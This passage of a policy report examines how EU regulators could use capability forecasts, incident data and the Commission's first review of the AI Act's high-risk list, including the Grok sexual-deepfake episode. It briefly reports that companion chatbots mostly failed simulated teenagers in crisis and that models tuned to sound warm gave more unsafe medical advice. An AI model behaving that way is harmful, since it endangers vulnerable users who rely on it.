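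*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including the attempts where people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of systematic error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The lead-time formula avoids this larger uncertainty because it uses only the doubling time, but small errors in the doubling time compound. An error of 10% in either direction in the 131-day figure would put the 18-month growth factor anywhere from 14 to 25.

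*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take a person between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's figures, leading models crossed the two-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025. Both of the faster doubling times include that period, so they may overstate how quickly models will get through harder tasks.

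The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) challenges such extrapolations in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If that gap stayed constant, it would delay any given ability by about five doublings, or some 22 months at the middle rate, but AI would still improve just as fast while a list was being amended. But Naam found that the gap grew between June and October 2026, which would mean that ability on real work doubles more slowly. Four months of data is limited evidence, but a regulator who cares about real workplaces should take it seriously.

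### Asking people, markets and machines

A trend only covers things that somebody has already measured several times. For anything else, a regulator has to rely on judgement.

**Expert surveys** collect estimates from people who work in the field, usually as a date or a probability, and report the median. They are good for covering many topics at once. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI researchers had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their timing "just right" after six years. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers was far less accurate on mathematics. The median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054, but AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

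People who know how to build AI don't necessarily know how to express uncertainty. Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked people to answer questions about AI progress with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that, on one question, at most half of them could be right, whatever the outcome.

In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's views and then revise their answers, a process meant to improve on a single round. Ojanen and colleagues ran a variant designed to bring out disagreements about European AI policy rather than to forecast capabilities. They invited 203 people in 2024 and heard from 29 across two rounds. Industry supplied two responses in the first round and one in the second, so a similar panel on capabilities would include few people who have seen unreleased models.

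**Panels of trained forecasters** include superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions about world events. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the participants deliberated in four stages. The output is a probability and the reasons for it, and the reasons are often more useful to an official than the number. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened before, which works well for elections and border disputes but probably less well for a technology whose progress has recently sped up.

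**Prediction markets** turn bets into probabilities. If a contract pays €1 when an event happens and trades at 30 cents, the implied probability is roughly 30%. Traders have a reason to correct a bad price, but only where enough of them care about the question, and few people would bet on whether exam-marking software will treat second-language pupils fairly by 2029. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) complains that markets offer only a small selection of general-interest questions, with wording that people exploit.

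AI systems may make forecasting cheaper. Alexander estimates that a superforecasting team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but a separate contest produced a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. A year earlier, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

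It is less clear whether the bots can answer conditional questions, which Alexander lists among the open problems. Regulators ask these questions most, such as how much harm would fall if the Commission listed a particular use. The answers are also hard to score because nobody can observe what would have happened had the Commission decided differently.

**Developers' own forecasts** draw on evidence that no outsider has, such as unreleased models and the computing power a company has booked for next year. They may be formal estimates or remarks by a chief executive. The drawback is that the forecaster has money at stake.

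Most serious attempts at forecasting combine several methods. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) draws on surveys, forecasting platforms and quantitative models, then checks whether shortages of chips, data or better algorithms would make the answer implausible. It concludes that AI able to match people at most economically useful mental work could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. That range justifies preparing, but it is too wide to help governments decide when to amend a regulatory list.

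### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability *p* that a forecaster gave and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is zero, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose a panel gives four AI milestones chances of 20%, 30%, 60% and 10%, and only the first three happen. The squared gaps are 0.64, 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.325, a worse score than the panel would have got by answering 50% every time.

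Forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance, saying so gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while saying 10% to look sceptical or 50% to look cautious raises it to 0.25. However, because the errors are squared, the score doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. To see that the panel in the example underestimated the pace of progress, an official has to compare its average forecast, 30%, with the share of milestones that happened, 75%.

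Many AI forecasts predict a quantity, such as a benchmark score, and the Brier score doesn't apply to those directly. A regulator can turn them into yes-or-no questions ("Will any model pass 80%?") or ask forecasters for ranges and count how often the result falls inside. A forecaster's 90% ranges should contain the result about nine times in ten.

Scoring a forecast isn't useful if the question is badly written. In a 2025 speech that Negele and colleagues quote, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that the EU now expected this the following year. The forecast had moved by more than two decades. Both versions gave a date, but "approach human reasoning" has no agreed test, so nobody can determine whether either was right.

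A usable forecasting question needs a date, a measurable outcome and a link to something on the list. One example is "By 31 December 2028, will a marking system on sale in the EU disagree with experienced examiners on a set of 1,000 school essays no more often than the examiners disagree with each other?" Marking essays is a use covered by Annex III, and the answer would affect how much harm the Commission should expect from it. The question should also name who will run the test and which version of the test counts. Corrections to a benchmark can raise every score, as happened with FrontierMath, and a test can run out of hard tasks, as METR's has.

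### The track record

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own for LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel. Epoch AI similarly scored a survey of forecasts for 2025. The table combines results from both.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths), end of 2025 | 40%, survey median | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
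| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60%, survey median | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (hacking exercises), end of 2025 | 62%, survey median | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4%, most forecasters | 5.7% | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | 23%, Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32%, Todd | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
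| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours, most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 | Todd |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion, superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

Todd's forecasts of 32% and 23% were higher than most other people's. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who heard a company leader promise something in six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

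The forecasting record is more mixed than Todd's title suggests. Epoch AI judged the 2025 median forecasts mostly good, except the one for Cybench. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out too high. The sample is also small. Only two of Todd's five formal forecasts missed the stated range, though both greatly underestimated the pace of progress. The misses are not independent either, because a single unexpected acceleration would throw off forecasts about maths, programming and revenue together.

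The errors also varied in size by subject. The FrontierMath result was about three times the forecast, while the result for the share of work tasks was 1.4 times the forecast. For Annex III, forecasts of adoption matter more than forecasts of maths scores, and this limited evidence suggests they have been more accurate. The largest errors were in forecasts of raw ability, which matters most for systemic-risk models.

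### Allowing for underestimation

If AI abilities tend to arrive sooner than forecast, an authority that waits until the forecast date is near will start amending its list too late. Suppose that in December 2026 a panel expects an ability to arrive in December 2028, and that an amendment takes 18 months. To finish by then, the authority should start drafting in June 2027. But if abilities have been arriving in half the time panels expect, this one is due in December 2027, and the authority should have started drafting in June 2026.

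The simplest correction is to apply the past error to new forecasts, as in that example. This is risky because the error varies. Doubling the speed implied by the survey medians for 2025 would have made an accurate FrontierMath forecast much too high. Forecasters also correct their own mistakes. Todd reports having fixed two by the end of 2025 and having been more accurate since, so a regulator who then adjusted his forecasts for the past error would be correcting for the same mistakes twice.

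It is better to fix the causes. Todd's first mistake was to place forecasts halfway between the old trend and a faster one that began in 2024, in case progress slowed again. The other was to think of scores in percentage points. On a hard test, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because both double the number of solved problems. Near the top of the scale the same holds for the problems that remain. Statisticians handle both ends by working with the odds of success:

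$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The scale removes one bias, but the forecast still depends mostly on the choice of starting point. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% at the start of 2025 to 40.7% at the end. Another step of the same size on this scale would have given 96% at the end of 2026, very close to what happened. But OpenAI's o3 had scored 24% around the start of 2025, and a forecaster who started from that score would have predicted only 60%.

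A regulator can also protect itself without correcting the forecast, by planning for a date earlier than the median. If a panel sees a 20% chance of some ability by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028, the regulator could prepare a draft rule in time for 2027. An unneeded draft wastes some officials' time, but this usually does much less harm than having no rule when the ability causes damage. Imposing duties on companies because of a 20% chance would be much harder to defend.

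Forecasts also need frequent updates. Until November 2026, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. That month, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Regulators who review forecasts only once a year could easily rely on one that the forecasters have already abandoned.

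### The forecasts that EU rules already ask for

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is the only part of EU rules that already calls for capability forecasts. The European Commission describes it as an adequate voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, presented on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, applies to systemic-risk models. Signatories write a safety framework that divides each systemic risk into tiers, mostly according to what a model can do. For biological weapons, one tier might cover models that give real help to a person with no training, and a higher tier might cover models that help experts design something new.

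Under Measure 1.1, each provider estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The provider can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, must explain its assumptions, and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers. Measure 3.1 lists forecasts of general trends as one kind of information providers can use to assess a risk.

These estimates could give the AI Office advance notice of the models most likely to need attention. But each company defines its own tiers, so one provider's "tier 3 by mid-2027" can't be compared with another's. The estimates also don't cover hiring, education or any other use in Annex III.

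Pooling forecasts could solve the comparison problem if companies first agreed on a common tier. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of companies that have signed the Code, chaired by the AI Office, would be an obvious place to do this. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* does not list pooled forecasts among the topics of the Taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026. The AI Office did present ways of using data on how people use models after release. Such data would help forecast adoption, where a regulator of listed uses has most to gain.

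How the answers are combined matters a great deal. Suppose five companies put their own chances of passing a common tier by the end of 2027 at 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 70%. The median is 40%, which sounds as though there is time. But a regulator needs to know when the first company will pass it. If the five chances were independent, the probability that at least one company succeeds would be

$$1 - (0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.3) \approx 95\%$$

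The five companies' chances of crossing are not independent, since all five depend on similar methods and chips. The chance that at least one will cross is probably between 70%, the highest single estimate, and 95%. A published median would not show this. The AI Office could instead collect the estimates in confidence and calculate the chance of a first crossing itself, so that rivals would not have to reveal their plans to one another.

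### Are developers' forecasts self-interested?

AI companies' forecasts are influenced by self-interest, but not always in the same direction. A chief executive who is raising money gains from promising rapid progress. When the same company writes to the AI Office, it may prefer to forecast a later date because an early one invites questions about its safeguards. A company that wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford might exaggerate how soon capabilities will arrive.

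Todd's comparison suggests that self-interest has not made public forecasts useless. Company leaders were too optimistic, as their self-interest would lead us to expect, but they were more accurate than superforecasters with nothing to sell. Company leaders know more, and they can partly make their predictions come true by spending money on them. Naam's figures also count against the idea that companies only ever hype their products, because the data OpenAI and Google published implied much shorter task lengths than outsiders had extrapolated.

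That record covers only statements to investors and the public. Nobody has a comparable record of estimates given to a regulator, where a company has more reason to understate upcoming capabilities. An official should therefore not simply extend a provider's timeline under the Code by the factor that worked for interviews.

Checking the evidence behind such an estimate is difficult even for an outsider with unusual access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues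 then moved their forecast dates earlier, largely because of METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, so readers of their forecast are relying on evidence they can't see.

The AI Office has powers that METR lacks, such as requesting information from providers. It could also ask an outside panel the same question and make the provider explain any large difference between the two estimates. Scoring is the easiest check because it requires only a dated estimate and a result, with no access to secrets. But it is slow, since a provider that updates its estimate once a year will have produced only a handful of scorable forecasts by the time the Commission reviews the whole Act in 2029.

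## Incident data and the first EU review of the high-risk list

Tests and forecasts deal with what AI systems can do. Most of the criteria for changing Annex III concern something else, namely how many people a system affects and what harm it does them. No single source of data covers both, for a reason that is easier to see in a formula:

$$\text{reported cases} = \text{uses} \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{use}) \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{harm})$$

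A regulator mostly wants to know how often a use ends in harm, but an incident database gives only the number of reports. Suppose that reports about tenant-screening software rise from 20 in one year to 40 in the next, while the number of checks landlords run rises from one million to four million. Reports per check have halved, but the software may not have improved, because newspapers may have covered a smaller share of the harm.

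The last factor varies widely between uses. Reporters usually hear about it when a self-driving car hits a cyclist, but a job applicant whom software rejects unfairly gets a standard rejection email and probably never learns that software made the decision.

### Reports and registers

Article 73 of the AI Act should make reports more likely, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to tell the national authority about serious incidents. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only 10 if someone has died and two if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. National authorities then notify the Commission.

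Under the 2026 amendment, some of these reports go directly to the AI Office. These are mainly reports about systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and about systems built into the largest online platforms, according to the amended Article 75, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. For example, OpenAI would report to the AI Office if it sold a recruitment tool running on its own model, while a small company selling a similar tool on the same model would report to its national authority.

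Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so the Commission will get reports only about uses already on the list. These reports could help it decide whether to keep an entry, but they will seldom help it decide whether to add one. Few reports about Annex III uses will arrive before December 2027, although providers of systemic-risk models have had a separate reporting duty since August 2025. Providers also can report only the incidents they know about. A hiring tool's breach of equality law would count as a serious incident, but the provider can't report it until someone notices the pattern.

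The EU's register of high-risk systems will show which products exist, because providers have to enter their Annex III systems and any system they have exempted through the filter in Article 6. The amendment deleted two fields from the entries for exempted systems, the summary of why the provider considers its system harmless and the countries where it sells the system. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but tenants' groups and researchers have no such right.

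A register also doesn't show how many people each product affects. A single entry could be a marking program that three schools use or one that 3,000 use.

### The OECD's incident monitor

Until companies start reporting incidents, most evidence of harm comes from the press. Of the incident databases, the European Commission relied most on the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. AI software searches public sources, mostly news coverage, for cases where an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and the OECD publishes a brief summary of each. The Commission counted 3,791 entries between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025, a little over seven a day.

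Collecting cases this way is inexpensive and works even for uses that no law lists. But the press probably misses most of the harm that worried the drafters of Annex III, such as unfair credit scores or exam marks, because it happens to one person at a time and is not very newsworthy.

The monitor also overcounts. It includes hazards, which are events that could have led to harm but didn't, and the Commission found some entries about purely hypothetical risks. Many others were copyright disputes or military matters, which the AI Act doesn't deal with. The Commission warned that the entries are incomplete and not fully verified, and that many come from outside Europe.

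The number of entries is also a poor guide to the number of victims. One entry might describe a single wrongful arrest, and another an app that has produced thousands of fake nude pictures. If entries about some use of AI doubled in a year, a regulator would have to read them before concluding anything.

### What governments could request after release

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that governments should link incident reports to data on how people use AI. Surveys already give a rough picture. The US Census Bureau, for example, asks businesses about their use of AI, which shows how quickly an industry adopts it but not what the software decides. Companies hold much more precise data, and the paper lists figures that governments could start requesting from them:

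- the number of users and the total volume of requests that a model handles
- that volume by industry and by region
- the purpose of requests, such as CV screening, therapy or medical advice
- how much an application uses other tools, such as a web browser, which is a sign of how far it could act on its own
- how many minutes a month the service is unavailable, which matters more as other organisations come to depend on it.

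For Annex III, the most useful data would be on what people ask AI systems to do. The register will not list a general chatbot as a therapy product if its maker never intended that use, even if people use it as a therapist, and only the company can see how common this is. The same data might show that many employers screen CVs with the same few systems. An applicant unfairly rejected by one employer's software would then probably be rejected elsewhere too, so the harm would be harder to escape.

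The information is spread across several companies. Duolingo sees what learners do in its app Duolingo Max, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft hosts a model from the French company Mistral for other developers. If people run an open-weight model on their own computers, there may be no company to ask.

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with voluntary requests. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives totals from payment companies, which they think could be a model for AI. However, companies that volunteer are unlikely to be typical. Governments could instead use a legal power like the one in Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the same office require businesses to hand over specific data. Either way, companies would have to anonymise the data or ask for consent, because users expect their conversations to stay private. Companies also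 don't want rivals to learn which industries buy from them.

The evidence that such monitoring reduces harm comes from other industries and is mixed. Accident investigation boards have sharply cut transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. Incident reports in health care work best when standard corrective action follows. The AI Act's annual review doesn't include this step, since Article 112 contains no trigger for corrective action.

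### How the Commission gathered its evidence

The Commission adopted its first annual review, COM(2026) 234, on 20 May 2026, but had collected nearly all the evidence a year earlier. In May and June 2025 the AI Office asked member states, through four subgroups of the AI Board, whether the lists needed changing. Most of those present saw no need to change the bans, and nine member states confirmed this in writing. Many said the same about Annex III, and seven confirmed it in writing. The member states had little experience to go on, because the bans had applied only since February 2025 and nobody was enforcing them yet.

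A public consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025 drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and five from consumer organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and around 20% wanted to add to Annex III, extend its entries or reconsider its areas. The Commission wrote that a "substantial number" considered Annex III adequate, but according to a footnote, it counted everyone who had not commented on the question as satisfied. The consultation was mainly about how to apply the high-risk rules, and many respondents probably took part to discuss that rather than the list itself. The 20% who asked for changes are therefore a more meaningful figure than the 80% counted as satisfied.

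The other main source was the OECD's monitor. (The Commission also consulted the AI Risk Repository of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, mostly to design its method.) Officials sorted the 3,791 incidents into six categories:

| Category | Share | Rough number | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI Act, or sufficiently covered by other EU laws | Almost half | Up to 1,900 | Privacy violations, copyright disputes, military uses |
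| Products under Annex I | About 10% | 380 | Medical devices, self-driving cars |
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | Not given | 400, including hypothetical risks | Deepfakes without a watermark |
| Hypothetical risks | Not given | Included in the row above | No harm at the time of the report |
| Bans in Article 5, or similar practices | About 20% | 760 | Sexual deepfakes, scams, emotion recognition at work |
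| Areas of Annex III | About 10% | 380 | Face recognition by police, fraud checks on people with housing benefits |

The rough numbers are calculated from the Commission's rounded shares; the Commission did not publish them. It closely examined only the last two categories, which together make up around 30% of the incidents.

Apart from these shares, the Commission used phrases such as "a considerable number" instead of percentages. It explained that the OECD's summaries are often too short for an official to classify a case under the Act. For instance, a summary might mention that police used AI to find a suspect in a crowd, but not whether they searched live video or old recordings, which the Act treats differently.

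That caution is sensible, but it leaves readers unable to judge how reliable the sorting was. When Prandi and colleagues used software to label benchmark questions, they published how well it agreed with human experts. The Commission published neither a similar check nor its labels, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise.

The categories also overlap. Officials could file a fake video of a politician under Annex III, because it concerns an election, and would then examine it. But if they filed it under Article 50, because it has no watermark, they would set it aside, expecting the transparency duties to reduce the problem once they applied.

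### What the Commission decided

The Commission left Annex III unchanged. It judged a few suggested additions, including certain AI systems for livestock farming, clearly less risky than the uses already listed. It took the same view of cameras that detect traffic offences or measure crowd density, mainly because the consequences of an administrative offence are milder than those of a crime. It also saw no case for listing most AI systems for self-study, because it found no incidents involving them.

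It put other uses on a list for further monitoring, of which these are the main ones:

| Use | Who or what raised it | Why the Commission is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy and companion chatbots | A member state and the consultation | Other rules may cover the worst cases, and it wants to see how they work in practice |
| Tenant screening, and access to telecoms and utilities | Consultation | It wants data on actual harm |
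| Car, home, professional liability and disability insurance | Consultation | It wants data on actual harm |
| Debt collection | Consultation | It wants to know how widely companies use AI for this, and the effect on vulnerable consumers |
| Critical infrastructure systems that are not safety components | Consultation | It wants to know how widely operators use them, and with what harm |
| Licences for driving, firearms or explosives | A member state | "Scant evidence" of high risk |
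| Political disinformation | Incident data | Other laws cover part of it, and guidelines may place some of it under the existing entry on elections |

Only the concern about political disinformation came from the incident data. Those about flats, debts and insurance came from people who wrote to the Commission. This is to be expected, because the incident database is built on news stories, but it means the Commission is waiting for evidence of harm in areas where its main source is unlikely to contain much. Serious-incident reports won't provide that evidence either, because these uses aren't on the high-risk list. The most promising source is probably national authorities, which the Commission has asked to look out for systems that belong to an Annex III area but match no entry.

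The Commission also considered new bans. It flagged emotion recognition in migration, addictive design, scams and malware creation for further monitoring but did not recommend banning any of them. In most of these cases, it thought existing law already covers the most harmful practices. For scams, it expects much to depend on how member states interpret the Act's requirement of "significant" financial harm.

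The Commission identified one "potential regulatory gap". The Act already bans systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses such as age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm. The Commission concluded that neither ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, because these systems don't manipulate their victims into doing anything, and a victim may never have used the system. It promised to analyse the gap further but did not propose a ban.

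### Where the ban on intimate-image systems came from

The ban in the 2026 amendment closes this gap, but the order of events suggests that the review did not lead to the ban.

The review was due in August 2025. *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had postponed the review because the rules for general-purpose models were more urgent, and that it would probably highlight trends rather than propose major changes. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which contained no new bans.

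In late December, xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Within days, people were using it to make sexual images of real women and girls, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026).

Estimates of the number of images differ widely. The Next Web reports a total of at least 6,700 on 5 and 6 January, citing AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, while Euronews (2026) reports about 6,700 an hour. *EU, apps that “strip” people are under scrutiny* (Dell'Omodarme, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million in eleven days, or about 11,000 an hour. The researchers may have used different definitions or samples, but with estimates this far apart, nobody had a good measure of the scale of the harm, even in the most publicised AI scandal of the year.

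By 15 January 2026, 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, had called for a ban on AI nudity apps, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). European Newsroom reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Parliament that month that the Commission was considering one.

Support for a ban was not yet solid. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince* describes a written answer in which Virkkunen argued that existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, already ensured a degree of compliance. That act governs how online platforms handle illegal content, so it could apply to X but would hardly apply to a small company that only sells an undressing app. The members leading Parliament's work on the Omnibus also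 left a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*.

On 10 March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position* that member states had added the ban to their draft position at the last minute, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole bill. Parliament's committees backed a ban on 18 March by 101 votes to nine, with eight abstentions. On 7 May, after nine hours of talks, negotiators reached a deal, which the European Commission welcomed in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* described the ban as coming "in the wake of the Grok scandal". The Commission adopted its review 13 days after the deal.

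The work behind the review may have played a small part in the amendment. In March the Commission told members of Parliament that it had examined whether the Act banned such systems and "concluded that they would not", according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026). It published the same conclusion in May. According to The Next Web, this admission supplied the political impetus for the amendment, but that seems overstated, because the press reported the Commission's answer on 11 March, a day after reporting that member states had added the ban. More likely, the answer removed one argument against the amendment, that the Act already covered the problem.

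The review might have mattered more if it had been on time. The Commission found the gap in incidents that had all entered the OECD's monitor by the end of May 2025. Several respondents also complained about AI-generated nude images in the consultation, which closed in July. If the Commission had published the review in August 2025, it could have included a ban in its November proposal, before Grok had the feature. It probably would not have done so, because most member states had just told it that the bans needed no change.

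### How well the review used its evidence

The Commission's stated method includes no capability tests or forecasts. For sexual deepfakes, capability tests would probably have added little. Software that undresses people in photographs already existed, and Apple's App Store used to host apps such as DeepNude, as Euronews notes. The main change in the winter of 2025 was that X, which has about 100 million monthly users by the company's own figures, made such a tool easy to access. Data on which platforms were adding image editing, or a forecast of how many people would use it, might have revealed that change, but a better benchmark for image quality would not have.

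Forecasts would also have been useful for Annex III, and Article 7 allows them. Yet for several of the flagged uses, the Commission asked for data on past harm. It could, for example, have asked forecasters how many landlords will screen tenants with AI by 2028 and weighed their estimate along with the few known cases.

The age of the data is a more serious weakness. The incident data ended 354 days before the Commission adopted the review. The Commission said it had limited the period to leave enough time for analysis. The text cites a Commission document from November 2025, so officials did revise it in the meantime. But they didn't mention Grok, and they still described the Omnibus as under negotiation almost two weeks after the deal.

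The Commission changed nothing, mainly because it thought it was too early. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, enforcement of the bans had not begun, countries were still appointing their authorities, and the guidelines on classification were unfinished. This reasoning is partly persuasive. Nobody can tell whether the duties work before companies have to follow them, and while it is unclear what an entry covers, an amendment might add something that the entry already includes.

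It is a weaker argument against adding a use. Tenant-screening software can prevent a family from renting a flat whether or not the AI Act applies. In 2025, officials could have compared its risk, at least roughly, with that of listed uses. The Commission made that comparison for traffic cameras and livestock farming, and found those uses less risky.

Accepting the argument now also means a longer wait. The amendment delayed the high-risk rules, so the practical experience the Commission wants will come 16 months later than planned. Serious-incident reports about Annex III uses can hardly inform any review before the one due in 2028.

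To its credit, the Commission published a list of the uses it is watching and its reasons, so anyone can check whether the next review contains new evidence on each use.

### The second review

The Commission wrote that its next assessment was due in 2026. It does not appear to have published it by early December. Its first assessment came more than nine months late.

For the second review, the Commission plans to collect data more systematically by coordinating monitoring at national and EU level. It will focus on the flagged uses, but it also intends to follow technological developments and changes in how people use AI. This monitoring could include capability tests and forecasts, though the Commission has not named any.

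The AI Office is at least gathering some of this material. On 16 November 2026 it presented a survey of technological developments to the Advisory Forum, a group of outside organisations that advises on the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the presentation covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The last topic has more to do with systemic-risk models than with hiring or housing, and it isn't clear whether the AI Office will use any of this work to review Annex III.

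The second review can also draw on some enforcement experience. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for both enforcement and the transparency requirements. If the Commission finishes the review in early 2027, it will have several months of complaints and investigations to examine. These might show, for example, whether telling people they are talking to a machine protects those who use a chatbot as a therapist. The Commission will still have no mandatory incident reports on software for hiring, credit scoring or exam marking.

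## Deciding when to add or remove an entry

The European Commission has published the uses it is watching, but not how much evidence it would need to list one. Article 7 sets out eleven criteria without weighting them. Officials therefore have to work out which criteria a test result can inform, and how to weigh the benefits of listing a use against the drawbacks.

### Where capability evidence fits

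Capability evidence can inform the criteria on likely use, autonomy and potential harm. A new ability can be an early sign of wider use. For example, if chatbots become better at spoken conversation and at remembering what a user told them last month, more people will probably treat them as friends. Tests of agents show how long a system can work without help, but the autonomy criterion also covers whether a human can override the result, which depends on how a school or employer sets the system up.

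The most useful tests of potential harm imitate real situations. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, describes a test of 25 popular chatbots in which researchers simulated teenagers in a crisis, such as having suicidal thoughts. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with only 22.2% for products sold as companions.

General benchmarks can miss differences in reliability between models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a study of language models tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

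Most of the other criteria are about people and laws, and capability tests provide no evidence on them. A test can't show whether a job applicant is free to refuse an automated interview, whether the applicant could win compensation, or whether harm has happened. A big jump in capability is a good reason to start collecting data on use, but the Commission would still need that data, and a plausible explanation of how the use could cause harm, before adding an entry.

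### A simple decision rule

A regulator could list a use when

$$p \times H \times r > c$$

Here *p* is the probability that the use seriously harms a given user in a year, *H* is the size of that harm in euros, *r* is the share of the harm that listing would prevent, and *c* is the yearly compliance cost per user.

Suppose 10 million people in the EU use chatbots for emotional support, a chatbot seriously harms one in 10,000 of them each year, and each case costs €100,000. The expected harm is €10 per user per year. If listing this use prevented a tenth of that harm, it would be worth €1 per user. If 60 companies each spent €100,000 a year on compliance, the cost would be €0.60 per user, so the regulator should list the use. If listing prevented only a twentieth of the harm, it would be worth €0.50 per user, which is less than the cost, so the regulator should not list the use.

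All of these numbers are invented, and *r* would be the hardest to replace with a real one. Capability tests, usage data and incident reports help to estimate *p* and *H*, but none shows how much good the duties would do. Nobody can know this yet for Annex III, because the duties have not started.

The compliance cost in the rule also doesn't include what users lose if a company withdraws a useful product to avoid the duties. The rule leaves out the information that listing produces, such as incident reports, which improves later decisions. And an average per user doesn't show which people are harmed.

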